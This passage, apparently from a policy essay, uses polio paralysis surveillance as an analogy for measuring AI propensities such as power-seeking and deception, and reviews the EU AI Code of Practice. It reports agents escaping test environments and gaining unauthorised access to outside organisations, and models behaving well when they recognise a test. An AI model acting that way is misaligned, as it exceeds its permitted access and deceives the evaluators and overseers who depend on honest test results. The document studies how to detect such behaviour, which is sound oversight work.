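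The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with this by asking health workers to look for something more common. They report every child under 15 with *acute flaccid paralysis* (AFP), a sudden weakness that leaves a limb limp. Polio causes it, but so do other conditions, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, and those continue at a fairly steady rate whether or not polio is present. Health workers collect stool samples from each child and send them to an accredited laboratory. Two main standards apply:

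- Each year, they should find at least one case of AFP *not* caused by polio for every 100,000 children under 15. Countries at higher risk aim for two or more.
- They should get adequate stool samples from at least 80% of the children. That means two samples taken at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of the paralysis, which reach the laboratory in good condition.

Clinics also send a report every week even when they have seen none, so that officials can tell zero cases from a missing report. Laboratories also look for harmless relatives of poliovirus, which are fairly common in children's stool samples. A laboratory that never finds any may be receiving samples spoiled by heat.

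Three hypothetical districts each have 400,000 children under 15 and report no polio. Each should find at least four cases of non-polio paralysis a year if the expected rate is one per 100,000 children, or at least eight if the rate is two per 100,000.

| | District A | District B | District C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-polio paralysis | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Rate per 100,000 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
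| Adequate stool samples | 8 of 9 | None | 3 of 9 |

In district B, either nobody looked for paralyzed children or nobody reported the ones they found. If such paralysis strikes eight children in an average year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. Even with an average of four, the chance is under 2%. District C's workers found the children but collected the samples too late or let them spoil, so they can rule out polio in only three children. Clinicians should examine the other six again 60 days after the paralysis began. If a child is still weak and experts cannot exclude polio, they record the case as "polio-compatible" and count it as a failure of surveillance rather than as a case without polio.

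Only district A's zero is strong evidence that polio is absent, and the same figures give a rough idea of how strong. Suppose 12 children in the district developed non-polio paralysis that year. Workers found nine and got adequate samples from eight, so a child paralysed by polio would have had about an 8 in 12 chance of a correct diagnosis, assuming polio cases are as easy to find as the others and the laboratory makes no mistakes. The chance of missing one polio case is then 1/3. If there were three cases, the chance of missing them all would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. In district C, where the chance of a correct diagnosis is 3 in 12, it would be 42%.

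Three paralysed children would mean roughly 600 infections, so even a district with good surveillance could miss the start of an outbreak. The earlier calculation for AI tests used the number of clean runs to put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. It assumed that a tester would recognise the behaviour whenever it happened, and the paralysis count is a way to test that assumption.

District A investigated nine suspected cases and none was polio, so it scored 0% on predictive value positive, one of the CDC's attributes for evaluating surveillance systems. German and colleagues normally regard a low figure as a sign of misdirected effort. But they also recommend tracking how many suspected cases staff investigate and rule out, and for a disease near eradication, those negative results are evidence that staff are still looking for it.

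### What polio surveillance costs and what it misses

Each suspected case needs a visit, two chilled samples, laboratory work and sometimes a second examination. District A did this for nine cases and found no polio. Worldwide, health workers investigate on the order of 100,000 cases of paralysis a year, and about 145 accredited laboratories test the samples. In 2021 wild poliovirus paralysed six children, and strains descended from the oral vaccine paralysed several hundred more. The eradication campaign has cost around a billion dollars a year, most of it for vaccination, and few other disease programmes could raise that much.

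Governments accept the burden of polio surveillance partly because they can't claim success without it. WHO's certification commissions normally require at least three years without wild polio, under surveillance good enough to have found it, so a country that stops looking can't be certified. Gavi's payments rewarded high numbers that governments reported themselves, whereas the commissions accept a count of zero only with evidence that the country searched for cases. Polio surveillance survived because the method was sound, a rule made it compulsory, and donors funded it for decades.

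The method failed in Nigeria. In August 2016 the country reported polio in Borno, a north-eastern state, after two years with no reported cases nationwide. The virus was most closely related to one last seen in Borno in 2011, so it had spread there undetected for about five years. Nigeria's national figures had met the standards, but health workers could not reach parts of Borno controlled by the armed group Boko Haram. Polio cases there were much harder to find than paralysis elsewhere, so the assumption behind the calculation for district A did not hold.

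Separate figures for each district help only if the districts are large enough. A district with 50,000 children should have one case of non-polio paralysis every year or two. Even with perfect surveillance, a district that averages one case a year will have none in 37% of years, so a zero there is only weak evidence of poor surveillance. Staff trying to meet a target can also be tempted to report children whose weakness is not really flaccid paralysis, which would raise the rate without improving the search for polio.

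Surveillance that looks for paralysis can also miss polio infections that don't cause it. In Israel in 2013, sewage samples contained wild poliovirus, but nobody was paralysed. Children there had received an injected vaccine that protects against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from living in the gut. Sewage testing can find such infections, but it can't identify who is infected, and it works best where many homes share a sewer.

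### Watching something that doesn't know it is watched

Governments exaggerated vaccination figures and health workers may pad paralysis counts, but surveillance does not change how pathogens behave. A district's success in finding other kinds of paralysis is therefore a fair guide to its chance of finding polio. An AI tester who plants examples of misbehaviour and detects all of them learns less, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

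Pathogens cannot recognise a test, but they can still evolve to escape one. In 2006, Swedish researchers investigating an unexpected fall in chlamydia cases in one county found a strain that lacked the piece of DNA that two widely used commercial tests detected. The strain had become common in the counties that relied on those tests because doctors did not treat the infections that the tests missed. AI training could have a similar effect if developers repeatedly corrected only the misbehaviour that their tests caught. Comparing areas that used different tests helped to expose the strain. Comparing the results of two independently designed tests might likewise expose misbehaviour that one of them missed, unless the model recognised both as tests.

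## Rules that could keep hard-to-measure properties in a programme

The UN's development indicators, PISA's extra skill and polio surveillance all kept difficult measures going with the help of a written rule. An AI programme could adopt similar rules, but each deals with a different cause of narrowing:

| Rule | Explanation it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list that shows gaps | Incentives; work that has moved | Editors repeat the same blank every year |
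| Maturity label | Weak measurement | A low label becomes permanent |
| Protected budget | Upkeep; incentives | Staff spend it on easy tests with impressive names |
| Rotating slot | Upkeep | Each property returns too rarely |
| Overlap of old and new versions | Upkeep | Old models are no longer available |
| Independent check series | Incentives | The checker depends on the developer |
| Proof of detection | Weak measurement | The planted cases are too obvious |

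### A list with room for blanks

A yearly report could fix its list of properties in advance and include an entry for each, even if the entry is "not measured". If power-seeking were not measured, for example, its entry would give the reason, the year it was last measured and the likely cost of a test. If a developer or government institute had tested the property elsewhere, the entry would refer readers to those results.

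Such a list would have made it easier to notice when the AI Index dropped the dangers of advanced AI systems from its definition of safety, because the editors would have had to delete an entry and explain why.

Yu and colleagues recommend something similar for individual benchmarks. They want each to have a section on the risks it leaves out and its assumptions about how people will use the model. Only 34% now state the risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues praise AIR 2024, the benchmark behind the AI Index's refusal rates, for comparing its coverage with that of three earlier benchmarks. The most comprehensive of the three covered 71% of the detailed risk categories that AIR 2024 took from regulations and company policies. But AIR 2024 doesn't specify which risks those regulations and policies might have missed.

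An editor could print "not measured" beside the same property in edition after edition without anyone finding a way to measure it. Each unmeasured property therefore needs a named person or organisation responsible for finding a method, and a date by which they must report back.

### What the European Code requires

The nearest thing to such a list in AI regulation is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. It sets out what is expected of companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The drafters assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

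The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, has an appendix listing ten propensities, including hallucination, power-seeking, discriminatory bias, lawlessness and colluding with other AI systems. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Power-seeking has a stronger position than hallucination because it appears in the definition of loss of control, while none of the four definitions mentions hallucination. In the public series, hallucination has priority over power-seeking.

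For loss of control, a developer who follows the Code must:

1. write scenarios in which the risk could materialise;
2. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour;
3. estimate the probability and severity of harm, although a rating such as "moderate" is enough;
4. define measurable risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable;
5. report the results to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation;
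6. update that report at least every six months, with some exceptions, while the model is among the developer's most capable.

None of this guarantees that developers will measure a model's rate of power-seeking. The evaluations must assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" may let a developer argue that capability tests are enough. Developers must base the tiers on capabilities, but they can choose whether to include propensities. A developer could therefore grade loss of control by whether a model can copy itself, without assessing whether it tends to do so.

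The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher on quick capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no *known* difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. A developer who has never tested a propensity won't know of any difference in it. The Code asks developers to allow a wide margin for such uncertainty, but requiring a propensity test before reducing these duties would be safer.

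Even a complete set of results might not reach the public. Developers don't have to publish more than summaries, and they have to publish those only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore collect years of comparable figures while the editors of a yearly report had none to publish.

The Code may already have influenced which dangers companies list, since manipulation and loss of control both appear in the framework OpenAI wrote for European and Californian rules.

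### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

Two incidents that summer had shown why propensities matter. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient and asked for more. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question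 raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions after an incident, but they won't produce a measurement that is comparable across developers.

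GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that even evaluations of biological risk, a well-studied danger, are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If the Code has not standardised those tests, it is unlikely to standardise power-seeking tests without more specific instructions.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still partly define the terms on which the Office judges them. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal developers' decisions, such as what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing, without telling them what to decide. The taxonomy would work well alongside a list of gaps. Signatories to an open letter that Uuk summarises go further and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results, because the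 most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves.

### Labelling immature methods

A programme that accepts only mature methods may leave out power-seeking for years, but printing every figure as if it were equally sound would mislead readers. The UN avoided both problems by sorting its indicators into tiers. An AI version could have three labels, based on how many of the steps that Voudouris and colleagues require a tester has completed:

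| Label | What the tester has done |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Recorded the behaviour in a fixed set of situations |
| Developing | Varied at least one incentive while keeping the rest of the test the same |
| Established | Measured the incentives independently, mapped their effects, and had another team reproduce the results |

Instrumental Choices, which ran each task in eight variants, would probably be labelled "developing". The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate would be labelled only "exploratory", because every model gets the same instruction about when to guess. Editors of a yearly report might find it awkward to give the hallucination rate, their most familiar number, a lower label than a new power-seeking test. But the label would correct the impression that the report includes hallucination because the theory behind its measurement is better.

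A low label can also become an excuse to stop trying to measure a property. When OpenAI moved self-replication to its list of research topics, it no longer had to measure self-replication at each major release. A programme should keep an exploratory property on the main list and review its label on a fixed date.

### Ten properties and 100 units

Suppose a yearly programme lists ten properties and has a budget of 100 units. Six are easy to test, and 500 runs per model takes 5 units for each. Another 10 units would raise one of them to 1,500 runs. The other four (power-seeking, sabotage, deception and collusion) need 15 units each.

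The programme's sponsors mostly use the easy figures and want them to be more precise. Without a rule, the editors put 90 units into those figures, and the remaining 10 are too few for a hard test. A new rule then reserves 30 units for the hard-to-measure properties and requires the editors to publish any gaps.

| | No rule | Reserve and published gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 runs for each easy property | 30 units | 30 units |
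| Extra runs for easy properties | 60 units (all six) | 40 units (four of six) |
| Hard properties | 0 | 30 units (two of four) |
| Unspent | 10 units | 0 |
| Properties with a figure | 6 | 8 |
| Gaps shown to readers | 0 | 2 |

Coverage rises from 60% to 80%, but two easy properties get 500 runs instead of 1,500. This widens their margin of error from about 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points at a true rate of 5%. If the programme also states that each remaining gap needs 15 units, a sponsor can see that another 30 units would complete the list. Publishing the gaps without a reserve would leave coverage at 60%, but readers would at least see the four blanks.

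The programme could always have afforded to test all ten properties. Basic tests of the easy ones and full tests of the hard ones would have cost 90 units in total, but the sponsors preferred extra precision. A reserve can therefore counteract poor incentives as well as rising costs.

A rule that protects a fixed amount preserves more hard tests when the budget falls than one that protects a share. If the budget falls to 80 units, a 30% share is 24, enough for only one hard test, whereas a fixed 30 units still covers two. Under a percentage rule, the editors should at least be able to carry over the 9 units left after one test, which would give them 33 the following year, enough for two.

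The Code has no such reserve. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A company could meet that requirement while spending nearly all of it on cyber-attack tests. The Code is more specific about time. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

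### Taking turns

With two hard tests a year, the editors could cover power-seeking and sabotage one year and deception and collusion the next. Over four editions, each property would have two figures instead of none. PISA's rotating domain shows that an organisation can keep including difficult subjects this way.

But a two-year gap matters much more in AI than in education, because the last edition's figure may describe models that nobody uses any more, and the developer may have released several others since. It might be better to measure power-seeking every year and rotate the other three properties through the second slot. Each of those three would then be measured only every third year, so the editors should print the date of the last measurement beside each one.

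### Changing a test without losing the series

When evaluators have to replace a test, they can run the old and new versions on the same models for one edition to see whether the results belong in one series. Suppose the old test gives two models power-seeking rates of 4% and 8%, and the new one gives 10% and 20%. Both new rates are 2.5 times the old ones, so the publisher has some reason to link the series. If the second model's new rate were 12%, it would be only 1.5 times the old one, and the publisher should mark a series break. In practice, the publisher would need more than two models to decide.

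An evaluator can repeat an old test only if somebody recorded exactly how it worked. Yu and colleagues recommend saving the model version, access date and settings, as well as the exact system prompt, scoring rules and version of any model judge. They warn that even small changes to a prompt can substantially affect judgments of safety.

In the budget example, repeating one hard test would use 15 units, or half the reserve, so editors should change only one hard test at a time. We also learn little from an overlap if every model scores zero on the old version, or if the developer has withdrawn the older models. Under the Code, developers are asked to describe how a new model's propensities differ from those of their other models, but not to run the same test on both.

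### A check that nobody trains for

An outside group could run a smaller, private test of the same property every year, much as NAEP provided a check on Kentucky's scores. With 400 independent runs per model, the margin of error at a true rate of 5% is about 2.1 percentage points. A test of that size would show that a developer's reported rate of 1% was too low, but it couldn't distinguish 4% from 5%.

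The Code goes further on this rule than on most of the others. It generally requires evaluations by outsiders who are financially independent of the developer. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of those tests without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the questions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should qualify.

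A developer that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account. If few groups qualify, this exception could become common. The Code also doesn't require developers to use the same evaluator or test for the next model, so it can produce many independent checks that never form a series. To create a series, someone other than the developers would have to pay for the checks and choose which tests stay the same.

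### Showing that a zero means something

Polio officials accept a count of zero only with evidence that health workers were finding other cases of paralysis. An AI evaluator could hide transcripts of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and count how many the graders catch. If graders catch a share *s* of misbehaviour and find none in *n* independent runs, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly:

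3 ÷ (s × n)

Suppose graders find 30 of 50 planted cases, a detection rate (*s*) of 0.6. If they then find no cases in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, compared with 1% if graders never missed a case. A programme could require any reported rate of zero to include this upper limit.

The planted cases must be about as hard to spot as real ones. SysAdmin's judge flagged all 40 trials in which the model had instructions to seek power, but a model that follows such instructions may do so openly. Researchers could instead train a model to quietly take access it doesn't need. The Code already accepts models built to misbehave, known as model organisms, as an evaluation method.

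Planted transcripts check the graders, but not whether the model recognised the test. If the model also noticed half the tests and behaved well in those, the chance of seeing and catching the behaviour would halve to 0.3, and the upper limit would double to about 3.3%. Nobody can yet reliably measure the share of tests a model notices. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, but it does not require a figure showing how well they succeeded.

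### Empty entries, weak numbers and old lists

Requiring developers to fill in every entry could make measurement worse. If a blank counts against a developer, its staff might ask the model whether it wants power and report the answer as a power-seeking rate. Yu and colleagues worry that even their own proposals could let companies engage in "compliance theater".

A programme could accept blank entries but set conditions for reporting numbers. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers define the harm they are measuring, state whose values decide what counts as harm, and compare the test with real use. By their count, 68% of safety benchmarks use isolated, single-turn exchanges. Such a benchmark shouldn't be able to fill an entry about what agents do during long tasks. A blank should stop being acceptable once one developer has published a rate with a method that others can use, because its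 competitors can then no longer say the property is too hard to measure.

A number that meets those conditions may still reassure people too much. Yu and colleagues suggest calling it an observed frequency instead of a probability, and adjusting it for how often the risky situation arises. For example, two agents might each take unneeded access in 2% of tests that present such a situation. If the situation arises in 1 in 100 of the first agent's jobs and 1 in 1,000 of the second's, their expected rates in use are 0.02% and 0.002%. Yu and colleagues also recommend adding a safety margin, as engineers do, and justifying any scale of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

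Readers may ignore these qualifications and rank the models anyway, so when a test has failed its detection check, the editors would do better to leave the score blank and explain why than to print it with a warning.

Fixed lists also go out of date. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to keep revising their tests with help from the people the harms affect, and to accept outsiders' reports of new failures. They also want known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, to count as safety problems. A programme could allow additions to its list at any time but removals only at a scheduled public review.

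The chairs who led the Code's drafting suggested reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, and updating it sooner in emergencies. They also asked for a unit to watch for new developments, because nobody at the AI Office had that job. On a two-year cycle, the first review would have come in mid-2027, a year after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But the 2025 text already covered cyber-attacks, lawlessness and loss of control, so broad categories may need revising less often than the tests for them.
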